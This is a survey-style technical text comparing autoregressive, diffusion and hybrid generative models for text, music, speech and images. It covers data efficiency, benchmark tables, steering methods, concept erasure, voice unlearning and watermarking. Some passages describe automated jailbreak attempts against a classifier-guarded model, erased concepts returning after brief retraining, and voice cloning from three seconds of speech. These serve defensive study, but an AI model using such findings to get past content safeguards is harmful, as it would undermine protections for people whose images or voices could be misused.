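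Xu and colleagues expressed this gain as an amount of data by fitting a curve for how the ordinary autoregressive models' loss falls as unique text increases. With 200 to 400 million unique tokens, those models would need 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text to match the masked-input ones. The estimate extrapolates to infinitely large models, so it is less certain than the measured losses. The test results are mixed. The largest gain was on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing gives 50%.

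This work also casts some doubt on the effective-data formula, which treats the penalties for a small network and for scarce data as separate terms and adds them. In Xu's experiments, scarce data hurt large models more than small ones. A formula that links the two penalties predicted the losses at 400 million tokens from those at smaller token counts with an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.027 for a Muennighoff-style formula.

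Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, trained single networks on both next-token prediction and masked diffusion. Each of their 50 models had 470 million parameters and processed 32 billion tokens, with training data ranging from all-new text to 250 million tokens repeated 128 times. At every level of repetition, a mixture of the two objectives did at least as well as either alone. At 128 repetitions, the purely autoregressive model learned quickly but then overfitted, while the purely diffusion model learned slowly. The mixed model learned quickly without overfitting.

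With 16 or fewer repetitions of the training data, spending between 1/256 and 1/16 of the training on masked diffusion was enough to produce models that were about as good as purely autoregressive ones at left-to-right prediction and clearly better than purely diffusion-trained ones at filling blanks. Samuel and Charpentier didn't vary the weight decay, so their experiment doesn't show how much mixing the two objectives would improve on a strongly regularised autoregressive model.

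### Does masking help autoregressive models?

The papers contradict each other most clearly on whether masking the input of an autoregressive model helps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed results in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using an autoregressive model with 150 million parameters trained on only 75 million unique tokens.

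| Study | How the input changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Hid some tokens from the whole network, 50 epochs | No improvement |
| Ni and colleagues | Masked from 10% to 90% of tokens, 96 epochs | Best at 10%, but far behind diffusion |
| Gao and colleagues | Masked a random share of each text, 120 epochs | Almost equal to diffusion |
| Chen and colleagues | Masked 15% of tokens | Loss fell from 4.015 to 3.910 |
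| Xu and colleagues | Added a masked copy to the clean text | Small gain on top of strong weight decay |

Differences in method could explain much of this. Masking makes the task harder and slows learning at first, so 50 epochs may have been too few for Prabhudesai and colleagues to see a benefit. The share of masked tokens also matters. Gao and colleagues drew a new share for every text, which left some texts nearly complete, and Xu and colleagues always included the clean version, so both models were regularly trained on the kind of input they would later receive. If Ni and colleagues masked the same high share of every text, their model would have had hardly any training on such input.

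Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) support the point about timing in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*. They trained existing language models further on 100 million tokens of mathematics. Accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply. Masking tokens at random from the start slowed early learning, so they masked only tokens that the model could already predict easily, and did so more often as training went on. This preserved the speed of early learning and delayed the decline.

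Masking may not be the best kind of noise either. When Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones instead of masking them, the loss fell to 3.841. They suggest that a wrong word is harder to handle than an obvious gap. Similarly, *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models trained with random tokens scale better than those trained with masking when data is scarce, but about equally well when compute is the limit.

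Chen and colleagues also tested whether order matters. Reversing half the training texts lowered the loss to 3.910, the same as masking. Moving the middle of a text to the end, as Tal and colleagues did for music editing, lowered it less, to 3.947. The best combination used 5% random tokens, reversed texts and occasional predictions several tokens ahead, and reached 3.805. Variety in the training problems therefore helps, whether it comes from noise or order. But the weight decay in all these runs was only 0.033, so some of the gain might disappear with the stronger decay that Xu and colleagues used.

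The papers also disagree about how soon repetition starts to harm an autoregressive model. Loss was lowest after about 5 epochs for Vicentino, 16 for Chen and colleagues, 8 to 32 for Xu and colleagues with weak weight decay, and 50 for Prabhudesai and colleagues. Samuel and Charpentier found no overfitting up to about 16 repetitions, but did from about 32. The datasets, model sizes and learning rates all differed, so none of these numbers is a safe limit for another model.

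### What repetition means for memorisation

In Prabhudesai's experiments, the diffusion model with the best loss had trained on each text 500 times, and the best autoregressive model 50 times. More exposure usually means more memorisation, but the diffusion model saw each text with different words blanked out each time. None of these matched experiments measured how much training text either family reproduces, so it is unknown which of the two models would copy more. A rising loss on new text indicates overfitting, but it doesn't measure how many training passages a model can reproduce.

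Copying has been measured directly only for diffusion, in small models like the MD4 models that Favero and colleagues trained on Wikipedia passages. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that copying began just as the loss on unseen text suddenly rose. If the same held for larger models, a diffusion model whose loss on unseen text was still falling after 500 epochs wouldn't yet be copying much in its unprompted output. It could still have memorised particular passages, because the loss is an average over all the text.

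Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that masking reduces copying. In their simplified setting, each text contains some details specific to it and some patterns shared with other texts. Ordinary autoregressive training can reach a low loss by memorising the specific details and almost ignoring the shared patterns. Masking makes those details unreliable, which pushes the model towards the shared patterns. They proved this for the simplified setting but didn't test whether their trained language models copy less of their training data.

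Ni and colleagues warn that heavy reuse of data raises the risk of memorisation, and call for stricter privacy checks on models trained this way. They also found that test scores can keep improving after the loss on unseen text starts to rise, so a developer who uses those scores to decide when to stop could train well past the point where copying begins.

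## What released systems in audio, images and text show

Released systems differ in data, size and tuning, so ranking them shows how good each family can be but not how much of that quality comes from the family. Modrzejewski and colleagues give the same caution about the tables in their October 2026 tutorial, which cover 105 music systems. Some industrial song generators train on five million hours of audio or more, while academic ones train on tens of thousands.

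### Music: which designs developers choose

The tutorial's tables of text-to-music systems divide as follows, with masked models counted as diffusion:

| Task | Autoregressive | Diffusion | Hybrid | Undisclosed or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental music | 3 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Songs with vocals | 9 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Diffusion dominates instrumental music, but hybrids are common in song generation, where the model has to fit words to a melody and keep several minutes of music coherent. An autoregressive model has the lyrics in its context and handles long-range structure well, but it needs a very long token sequence to capture acoustic detail. Diffusion produces that detail in parallel, and some flow-matching systems generate a full song in seconds. But a model that generates the whole song at once has no built-in way to time each line of the lyrics.

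Six of the 22 instrumental systems are reported to generate music faster than it plays, and all six use diffusion or masking for at least part of the process. No such measurement is reported for the three autoregressive systems, so the tables don't show how much slower they are.

### A song in blocks

*DiffRhythm 2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined autoregression and diffusion to solve the problem of timing the lyrics. The original DiffRhythm generated the whole song at once and needed a timestamp for every sentence of the lyrics. ACE-Step, another flow-matching system, avoided timestamps by tying its internal representations to those of a speech model, but Jiang and colleagues say this made the music worse.

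DiffRhythm 2 divides the song into blocks of equal length. It generates the blocks in order and uses flow matching within each one:

1. The network processes the lyrics and a style prompt, and stores their keys and values.
2. The sampler fills the first block with random noise.
3. Flow matching turns the noise into music latents over several steps, using the stored keys and values as context.
4. The network processes the finished block once more and adds its keys and values to the store.
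5. The sampler moves on to the next block, and stops when a block contains a special end marker.

A decoder then turns the latents into sound. The network's prediction for block $i$ is

$$\hat{v}^{\,i}=f_\theta(S,L,z^{<i},z^i_t,t^i)$$

where $S$ is the style prompt, $L$ the lyrics, $z^{<i}$ the finished blocks, and $z^i_t$ the current block at time $t^i$ between noise and music. Because the finished blocks no longer change, the model can cache their keys and values, which ordinary flow matching can't do.

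Training is harder to arrange because each noisy block needs clean versions of the blocks before it. Jiang and colleagues put a clean copy and a noisy copy of the song into the same input sequence. An attention mask lets each noisy block use only itself and the clean blocks before it. This doubles the length of the music sequence, so they built an autoencoder that needs only five latent frames per second. The longest song, at 210 seconds, takes 1,050 frames, or 2,100 with both copies.

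Jiang and colleagues also had to experiment with the end marker, because continuous latents have no equivalent of an end-of-text token. When they used random values far from those of ordinary latents, the model produced loud noise near the end of the song. With values too close to ordinary latents, it couldn't reliably determine when to stop. A frame of all ones worked best. The finished system outperformed existing open-source song generators in both listening tests and automatic measures.

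### A planner and a renderer

In the other common hybrid, an autoregressive model writes a plan for the song and a diffusion model turns the plan into sound. With $c$ for the lyrics and description, $m$ for the plan and $a$ for the audio, the probability of a recording adds up over all the plans that could lead to it:

$$P(a\mid c)=\sum_{m}P(a\mid m,c)\,P(m\mid c)$$

Modrzejewski and colleagues describe Qwen-Music, whose three-billion-parameter planner first generates a melody as a series of tokens, then generates tokens for the song's content. A diffusion transformer renders these as audio. Because the melody is a separate part of the plan, a user can supply the melody of an existing song to produce a cover version. In blind tests with experts, Qwen-Music matched the strongest closed commercial systems.

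This design is weakest where the planner passes its plan to the renderer, because the renderer is trained on plans extracted from real recordings but in use receives the planner's own plans, which contain mistakes. One group of developers now trains the renderer on imperfect plans for this reason. A planner isn't essential, since WanSong, another industrial system from 2026, produces songs of several minutes with a single flow-matching model.

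In *CPR*, Jing, Zhang and Wu (2026) compared all three designs on a narrower task, playing a given piano score with the sound of a reference recording. MIDI-VALLE predicts its main tokens autoregressively, P-MUSE uses flow matching on the whole clip, and CPR generates the clip a tenth of a second at a time, using flow matching within each segment.

| | MIDI-VALLE (autoregressive) | P-MUSE (flow matching) | CPR (hybrid) |
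|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference sound | 83.4% | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy of notes and their timing (F1) | 63.7% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| FAD (lower is better) | 0.390 | 0.161 | 0.129 |
| Naturalness, rated by listeners from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 3.86 | 4.07 |

MIDI-VALLE was at a disadvantage because it accepts only three seconds of reference audio, and the ratings come from 13 listeners and 14 clips. The ranking also seems to be weak evidence about the model families. When Jing and colleagues changed only the way CPR, the hybrid, encodes the timing of notes and audio, its note accuracy fell from 78.4% to 64.4%, a drop larger than its lead over flow matching.

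### Speech: cloning a voice from a few seconds

Speech allows a closer comparison because many developers use the same test, Seed-TTS-Eval. The system receives a short recording of a speaker who was not in its training data and must read a new text in that person's voice. The standard recording lasts about three seconds, according to the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026). Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* had already shown that an autoregressive model could clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and developers now use the same test for diffusion systems. Someone who wants to imitate a voice therefore needs only a few seconds of speech with either type of model.

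The error rates are again based on a speech recogniser's transcript, with errors counted by character for Chinese and by word for English. The similarity score measures how closely the two voices match, using numerical descriptions of each from a speaker-recognition network, and higher is better. The figures for the last three systems come from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *JoyAI-Voice 2.0*, and the others from the Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-AudioDiT*.

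| System | Design | Errors, Chinese | Errors, English | Similarity, Chinese | Similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | | 1.26% | 2.14% | 0.755 | 0.734 |
| Seed-TTS, main version | Hybrid | 1.12% | 2.25% | 0.796 | 0.762 |
| Seed-TTS, diffusion version | Diffusion | 1.18% | 1.73% | 0.809 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-TTS | Autoregressive | 1.22% | 1.23% | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| F5-TTS | Flow matching | 1.56% | 1.83% | 0.741 | 0.647 |
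| LongCat-AudioDiT | Flow matching | 1.09% | 1.50% | 0.818 | 0.786 |
| CosyVoice3 | Hybrid | 1.12% | 2.21% | 0.781 | 0.720 |
| dots.tts | Hybrid | 0.94% | 1.30% | 0.810 | 0.771 |
| FireRedTTS3 | Hybrid | 1.01% | 1.64% | 0.809 | 0.772 |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | Hybrid | 0.74% | 1.27% | 0.771 | 0.739 |

*Seed-TTS* (2024) describes an early case of one group building both kinds of speech model. It presents the main version as autoregressive, but later papers class that version as a hybrid because diffusion produces the final sound. The diffusion version cloned voices more closely than the main one and made fewer errors in English, though slightly more in Chinese. The exact architecture was never disclosed, so outsiders can't tell how evenly the two versions were matched.

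Among the newer systems, an autoregressive model has the lowest error rate in English and a hybrid has the lowest in Chinese. LongCat-AudioDiT, a pure flow-matching model, has the highest similarity among them in both languages.

Most of the newer hybrids generate continuous latents in small patches. In JoyAI-Voice 2.0, a patch covers 80 milliseconds. A language model processes the text and all the earlier patches, and a small flow-matching network uses the model's output to generate the next patch. Speech can therefore start playing before the whole sentence has been generated, and the continuous latents avoid the loss of vocal detail that comes with discrete tokens. But each patch becomes input for the next, so errors can build up. To limit this, Chen, Dong and colleagues also pass every patch through a frozen speech-recognition encoder, which keeps the words and discards most of the noise.

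### What else could explain the differences in speech

The representation matters at least as much as the model family. The LongCat team trained the same one-billion-parameter flow-matching model on two kinds of latent. One encoded the sound wave directly, and the other encoded a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each pitch has over time. Similarity in Chinese was 0.812 with the direct encoding and 0.706 with the spectrogram, a larger gap than between any two systems in the table. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) likewise credits its close imitation of voices to continuous latents, which autoregressive models of discrete tokens can't use.

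More accurate latents don't always improve the generative model. When the LongCat team gave each latent frame more values, the autoencoder rebuilt real speech better, but the speech model trained on those latents got worse. Tal and colleagues had found a similar conflict in music.

The systems also differ in training data. F5-TTS trained on 100,000 hours of speech, according to its summary on Hugging Face, the largest LongCat model on a million, and JoyAI-Voice 2.0 on "millions of hours". The amount of data can't explain all the differences between systems. The smaller LongCat model, trained on 100,000 hours, had a similarity of 0.812 in Chinese, and the version with 3.5 times the parameters and ten times the data reached only 0.818. These figures don't show how much speech each family needs, because no developer trained both families on datasets of different sizes.

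The sampler can also change the results. A flow-matching speech system places the voice sample and the unfinished speech side by side and updates both at every step. Training penalises errors only in the new speech, so the voice-sample part drifts from its correct values. The LongCat team fixes this by overwriting that part with the correct noisy version at each step. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) corrects a similar drift, raising the English similarity of F5-TTS from 0.664 to 0.685.

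### How far to trust the speech scores

Nearly every system in the table has a lower error rate than real recordings, and most have higher similarity scores. A clone can score higher without sounding more like the person, because it can stick closely to the sample while the person's tone varies from one sentence to the next. At this level, further gains in either score are weak evidence that the speech is more convincing.

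The ranking also depends on the network that measures similarity. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, tested several systems with two such networks. On the Chinese test, the network used in the table above scored LongCat-AudioDiT higher than their own hybrid (0.818 to 0.792), while the other scored the hybrid higher (0.847 to 0.806).

Some developers also train their models directly for the two quantities that the test measures. Chen, Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward JoyAI-Voice 2.0 for few transcription errors and a high similarity score. Xiang and colleagues found that speech consistently became less natural and expressive as they pushed error rates lower, so they stopped short of the lowest rate they could reach.

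Results for one system can also differ between papers. *GEPARD* (2026) describes a test in which one team ran seven voice-cloning systems on the same 1,088 English prompts. Qwen3-TTS had a word error rate of 1.7% in that test and 1.23% in the table. That difference, about half a percentage point, is larger than the gap between Qwen3-TTS and LongCat-AudioDiT.

Xiang and colleagues also built harder tests. In one, systems had to read out expressions such as dates, prices and formulas correctly. In another, they had to read passages that last one and a half to three minutes in a single pass:

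| System | Design | Expressions read correctly, Chinese / English | Errors in long passages, Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | Autoregressive | 57.0% / 60.5% | 2.8% / 4.8% |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | Flow matching | 2.0% / 7.4% | Too high to include |
| CosyVoice3 | Hybrid | 59.3% / 54.2% | 25.4% / 23.2% |
| dots.tts | Hybrid | 38.6% / 46.9% | 34.5% / 29.2% |
| VoxCPM2 | Hybrid | 55.4% / 48.6% | 0.5% / 3.2% |
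| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | Hybrid | 68.7% / 65.7% | 2.2% / 5.0% |

The pure flow-matching model did very badly on both long passages and text with dates and prices, although it had been among the best on short, plain sentences. Its training clips lasted at most 60 seconds, which could explain its failure on long passages without any fault in flow matching itself. Its trouble with dates and prices may come from its small text encoder, since many of the other systems build on language models trained on large amounts of text. The hybrids' error rates on long Chinese passages ranged from 0.5% to 34.5%, so the label "hybrid" is a poor guide to reliability.

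Listeners' preferences offer a check on the automatic scores. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, asks people to choose between two clips without knowing which system made them. On July 16, 2026, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS ranked first on the firm's leaderboard, though its lead over the next system, Simba 3.2, was within the margin of error. The leaderboard uses each company's ready-made voices, so it measures how pleasant and natural the speech is, not how well a system clones a voice.

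### Images: coarse to fine, or one token at a time

Older autoregressive image models predicted a grid of tokens row by row, like text. VAR, which researchers at ByteDance and Peking University introduced in 2024, instead predicts an image at increasing resolutions. Its compressor encodes the image as ten grids of tokens, from 1 × 1 to 16 × 16. Each grid adds detail missing from the coarser ones, much as each list in residual vector quantisation reduces the remaining error.

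VAR generates each grid in one pass, using all the coarser grids as context. The ten grids hold 680 tokens but need only ten passes, whereas a row-by-row model needs 256 passes for a single 16 × 16 grid. VAR is still autoregressive, because each grid depends on the ones before it, but like diffusion, it generates the overall composition before the details.

MAR, also from 2024, keeps the tokens at one resolution but makes them continuous. It starts with every position unknown and fills in a random group in each round. A small diffusion module generates each token, replacing the list of probabilities that an ordinary autoregressive model uses to choose from a fixed vocabulary. This adds little computation, because the large transformer runs only once per round and only the small module runs repeatedly.

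On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, VAR had a reported FID of 1.73 and MAR had a reported FID of 1.55. DiT, a widely used diffusion transformer from 2022, scored 2.27. Lower is better, but real photographs that the models hadn't trained on score about 1.78, so FID, like the speech scores, can no longer separate the best systems well.

Commercial products also use both families. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model, but the company described the image generator it added to GPT-4o in March 2025 as autoregressive. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two image generators from 2024, use flow matching.

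### Text: speed against accuracy

In text, autoregressive models had a long head start, and developers of diffusion models mostly compete on speed. In 2025 Inception Labs reported that the smaller version of Mercury Coder, a diffusion model for programming, generated 1,109 tokens per second on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Google reported 1,479 tokens per second for Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model it demonstrated in May 2025.

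Google compared Gemini Diffusion with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small autoregressive model from the same year. The diffusion model nearly matched Flash-Lite on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, scoring 89.6% against 90.2%. It scored much lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with 40.4% against 56.5%.

LLaDA 2.0, which Ant Group released in late 2025, scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters. Its developers reported an average score of 73.2 across a broad set of tests, compared with 73.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an autoregressive model with 30 billion parameters. A version tuned for speed generated 535 tokens per second, about twice as many as the autoregressive models they timed.

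LLaDA 2.0, however, is only a partial test of diffusion. Its developers converted it from trained autoregressive models, so much of what it learned came from next-token prediction. It also generates text in blocks from left to right, which makes it a hybrid like DiffRhythm 2. The conversion avoids much of the extra compute that diffusion needs to learn from fresh text.

In *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models*, Karami and Ghodsi (2026) tried to reduce that extra compute by changing the network. A masked diffusion model normally learns from one level of masking at a time. Karami and Ghodsi sort the tokens of each training text in the order the model would fill them in, then use an attention mask to hide every token that would still be blank. The network can then learn every step of filling in a text in a single pass, much as an autoregressive model learns to predict every next token at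 once.

Their model trains on tokens in both left-to-right and random order. To generate faster, it can split a text into several streams. It writes the first token of each stream one after another, so that the streams fit together, then extends all the streams at once. With two streams, generating eight tokens takes five passes, two for the opening tokens and three for the rest. The model did better than earlier diffusion models on standard language tests after far fewer training steps.

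## How developers can steer, filter and mark the output of each kind of model

Developers can change an autoregressive model's probabilities before it draws each token, and they can push a diffusion model's unfinished sample towards or away from particular content. With either kind, they can also change the weights after training or mark the output so that a detector can recognise it.

### Changing the next token

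The simplest intervention is to add a number to a token's logit, which makes the token more or less likely, or to set the token's probability to zero. At every step, grammar-constrained decoding tracks which tokens could still lead to valid output, such as a correctly formed database record, and bans all the others. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that training alone got a model to follow complex output formats 93% of the time, and that constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Constrained decoding guarantees only the format, so a correctly formatted date can still be wrong.

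Banning tokens one at a time can also distort what the model writes. Suppose it continues "the cat" with "fell" 90% of the time and "woke" 10% of the time. After "fell" it writes "asleep" 99% of the time and "over" 1%, and after "woke" it always writes "up". If a rule bans "asleep", two texts are still allowed, and "woke up" is about eleven times as likely as "fell over" under the model's original probabilities (0.1 against 0.009). But the ban takes effect only after the model has chosen "fell", when "over" is the only word left, so it writes "the cat fell over" 90% of the time.

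An early mistake spreads in the same way, because every later token depends on it and an ordinary autoregressive model can't go back and change it. Tal and colleagues suspected this was why their music model lost realism under chord and melody controls. The model can sometimes recover, though. In *Obliviate*, when Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) removed a harmful prompt partway through generating an image, the autoregressive model tended to drift towards neutral content.

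Masked diffusion makes constrained decoding harder, because the software must check whether the remaining blanks can still be filled to produce valid text. Early mistakes can persist here too if the sampler never revisits a token. Some newer models, including LLaDA 2.1, can revise tokens they have already written.

### Checking output before it is finished

An autoregressive model writes text in order, so a second model can score the answer as it is generated and stop it partway. In January 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested a system with one classifier for the user's prompt and another that scored the answer token by token. On 10,000 automatically written attempts to obtain harmful answers, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The system increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Both classifiers ran together, so the result doesn't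 show how much the check on partial answers contributed. Users may also see part of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it.

A diffusion model's early estimates of the finished picture are blurry, so a classifier may not recognise anything until later in the process. Half-finished text from a masked diffusion model has gaps that can hide its meaning. Hybrids that generate in blocks allow a compromise, since a filter can check each completed block before the user sees it.

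### Guiding a diffusion model away from a concept

Guidance normally strengthens a prompt, but it can also weaken an unwanted concept. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes an additional prediction with a description of unsafe content as the condition. In simplified form, it subtracts that concept's effect from the guided prediction $\tilde{f}$:

$$\tilde{f}_{\text{safe}}=\tilde{f}-v\,\bigl(f(\text{with unsafe concept})-f(\text{without any condition})\bigr)$$

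In the earlier guidance example, the prediction was 0.1 without the prompt and 1.0 after guidance. If the prediction for the unsafe concept is 0.3 and the strength $v$ is 2, the corrected prediction is 1.0 − 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.6. The full method corrects only values that the prompt is pushing towards the concept. It also skips the first few steps to preserve the image's composition. At its strongest setting, it cut the share of inappropriate images on its developers' test prompts by about three quarters.

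*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods that intervene elsewhere: SAFREE, which moves the numerical representation of the prompt away from unsafe directions, and DVE, which removes a concept from the velocity of a flow-matching model. An ordinary autoregressive model has no velocities or noise predictions, so these methods don't transfer to it directly.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a component to edit that both kinds of model share, and chose the "values" in the attention layers, which carry information from the prompt into the picture. Swapping the values for "cat" and "dog" in FLUX changed the animal, while swapping the keys had little effect. To remove a concept, their method removes the part of each value that points in the concept's direction. For example, if the concept's direction is (1, 0), a value of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). They report that this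 removed concepts from both diffusion and autoregressive image generators without retraining, while largely preserving other content.

### Control networks and starting noise

A text prompt can't easily specify a pose or the exact outline of a building. ControlNet, a 2023 method for image diffusion, adds a trainable copy of part of the network that receives an outline, pose or depth map. The copy's output goes into the original network, whose weights stay fixed. The weights connecting the two start at zero, so the copy doesn't affect the original network's output until training changes them.

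Music Control Net does the same for sound, while JASCO, the flow-matching music model that Tal and colleagues built on, feeds its controls in alongside the noisy audio. JASCO averages a drum track over three frames at a time and compresses it to two numbers per frame, which keeps the rhythm but discards most of the instruments' sound. *Joint Audio and Symbolic Conditioning for Temporally Controlled Text-to-Music Generation* reports that ordinary guidance made the model follow these controls but ignore the instruments in the text prompt. Giving the text its own share of the guidance worked better:

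$$\tilde{v}=1.5\,v(\text{text and controls})+0.5\,v(\text{text})-v(\text{neither})$$

On MusicCaps, melody accuracy was 49.1% for JASCO, 47.1% for Music Control Net and 44.0% for the autoregressive MusicGen. But when a matched experiment fed controls to both kinds of model the way JASCO does, the autoregressive model followed melodies more closely. The method of feeding in controls may therefore matter more than the model family.

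Developers can also steer a diffusion model without changing the network, by optimising the starting noise. DITTO, a 2024 method for music, generates a clip and measures how far it is from a target such as a loudness curve. It then calculates how each value of the noise contributed to the difference, adjusts the noise and repeats. This takes many complete generations per clip, although a successor that uses a distilled model is at least ten times faster.

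### Editing real recordings and pictures

Most diffusion models can also edit real material, either by filling a gap without changing the rest or by changing the style of the whole. *FlowSonic* (Boudaghi and Zare, 2026) changes the instrument or genre of a real recording. It runs the flow backwards to turn the recording into noise, as Tal and colleagues did in their zero-shot editing, and then generates from that noise with a new prompt. To preserve the musical structure, it reuses attention patterns saved during the backward run.

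Small errors in the backward run carry over into the new version. Euler's method, which uses only the current velocity, adds to them. Boudaghi and Zare instead combine the current velocity with the previous two, using weights of 23/12, −16/12 and 5/12. The first steps have no earlier velocities, so they use velocities from the backward run. They report that their method follows the new prompt and preserves the original music better than existing editing methods.

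People can use the same abilities to repair recordings and images or to falsify them. VoiceBox, a flow-matching speech model from Meta, removes noise, fills gaps and imitates voices with a single mechanism. It has to match the speaker's voice, pace and background sound whether it is replacing a word drowned out by a cough or inserting one the speaker never said. Likewise, a picture editor has to continue a photograph's light and texture whether it is rebuilding a torn corner or adding a person who wasn't there. The model receives only the surroundings and the request, which don't establish what really happened.

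Making the infilling worse would therefore harm both uses. Developers can instead limit who gets the model, block particular voices or mark the output. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of the best voice-cloning models remain closed or restricted because of such concerns. Autoregressive models present the same problem once their developers train them to infill, as Tal and colleagues did with music.

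### Removing a concept after training

A filter or a change to guidance leaves the model's weights as they were. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer produces, say, nudity or a particular artist's style. The diffusion method ESD does this by training a copy of the model towards a reversed form of guidance:

$$f_{\text{target}}=f(\text{without }c)-\eta\,\bigl(f(\text{with }c)-f(\text{without }c)\bigr)$$

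If the original model predicts 0.4 with the concept and 0.1 without it, and $\eta$ is 1, the copy learns to predict −0.2 when a user asks for the concept.

Shakibania and colleagues found that directly applying this formula to next-token logits ruined an autoregressive model's pictures before it removed the concept. The two predictions came from separate runs whose partial pictures soon differed, so the difference between the predictions reflected more than the concept. They fixed this by using the same partial picture for both. They also trained on every token of a picture at once, and they matched whole probability distributions because many different tokens can be equally good in a picture. On the autoregressive model Liquid, the score for explicit content on a deliberately difficult set of prompts fell from 91.58 to 3.15.

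Dependence between tokens also caused problems in earlier work on autoregressive image generation. *EAR* (2025) accumulates its updates over windows of tokens, so that changing one token doesn't disrupt those that depend on it. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) adds auxiliary tokens to coarse-to-fine models like VAR to limit the accumulation of errors.

Removed concepts often return when someone trains the model further. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that brief additional training restored, in convincing detail, objects that two common methods, ESD and UCE, had removed. It concludes that such methods may block access to a concept while leaving the model's ability to draw it largely intact.

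*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested whether Van Gogh's style, once erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, returned after 100 steps of training on images in that style. The erasure rate, which is the share of test images in which a classifier doesn't detect the style, fell from 92% to 72.5% for AdvUnlearn, a method that accounts for recovery attempts during its own training. ESD and three other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. The paper's own method, CeFlune, began highest, at 99%, and ended at 0%. The paper presents this easy recovery as a possible advantage if a developer later wants the concept back, but it would be a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

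Removed objects may return sooner than removed styles. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a removed golf ball reappeared after further training on only 50 images. The paper suggests that the network stores an object in fewer places than a style, so less has to change for the object to return. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that most removal methods were designed with little attention to later training. All these return rates come from diffusion models, so it remains open whether concepts return as easily in autoregressive models.

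### Removing a voice

A voice is harder to remove, because a cloning system can imitate people whose voices were not in its training data. Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox from scratch without ten speakers, and it still imitated them almost as well from a short sample. Their more successful method, teacher-guided unlearning, first uses the original model to generate speech from text without a voice sample, which produces a random voice. It then trains the model to generate similar speech in a random voice whenever the sample comes from one of the ten speakers.

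Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, repeated the experiment on F5-TTS and added a method without training. They average the network's internal activations over 30 other speakers, find the direction in which the protected speaker differs, and subtract it during generation. The table gives the similarity between the generated speech and the voice sample:

| Model | Method | Voices to remove (lower is better) | Other voices (higher is better) |
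|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox | None | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| VoiceBox | Retrained without the speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| VoiceBox | Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 |
| VoiceBox | Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| F5-TTS | None | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| F5-TTS | Sample-guided unlearning | 0.106 | 0.290 |
| F5-TTS | Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| F5-TTS | Subtraction during generation | 0.477 | 0.678 |

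On VoiceBox, teacher-guided unlearning reduced the similarity to about that between two different people's voices. On F5-TTS, it left much of the resemblance and damaged other voices, so success on one flow-matching model doesn't guarantee success on another. Lee and colleagues used the original developers' code but may not have tuned it as well for F5-TTS.

Subtraction needs only one sample per person. It also worked on speakers outside the training data, reducing similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, though a noticeable resemblance remained. The system applies it only to people who have opted out, so other voices are unaffected as long as it identifies those people correctly. Both speech models use flow matching, so these experiments don't show how well a speaker's voice could be removed from an autoregressive model.

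### A watermark in the token probabilities

A watermark doesn't prevent misuse, but it can help to identify generated material afterwards. In the red–green scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a secret key and the previous token determine a random-looking division of the vocabulary. Half the tokens are "green" and the rest are "red", and the division changes after every token. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to the logits of the green ones. If they had a combined probability of 0.5 and $\delta$ is 2, their new probability is

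$$\frac{0.5\,e^{2}}{0.5\,e^{2}+0.5}\approx 0.88$$

A ten-token text without the watermark would have five green tokens on average, and one with it would have about nine. The detector needs only the key and the text. It works out the colour of each token and calculates how often chance would produce as many green ones:

| Green tokens out of ten | Probability by chance of at least that many |
|---|---|
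| 8 | 5.5% |
| 9 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

To wrongly flag at most 1% of unmarked texts, the detector must require all ten tokens to be green, and it then catches only about 28% of marked texts. With 100 tokens, the threshold is 63 green tokens, and a marked text would have about 88, so the detector would almost never miss one. Real text is harder to mark because the model is often nearly certain of the next token. If it gives a red token a probability of 0.99, the same $\delta$ raises the green tokens' combined probability only from 1% to about 7%.

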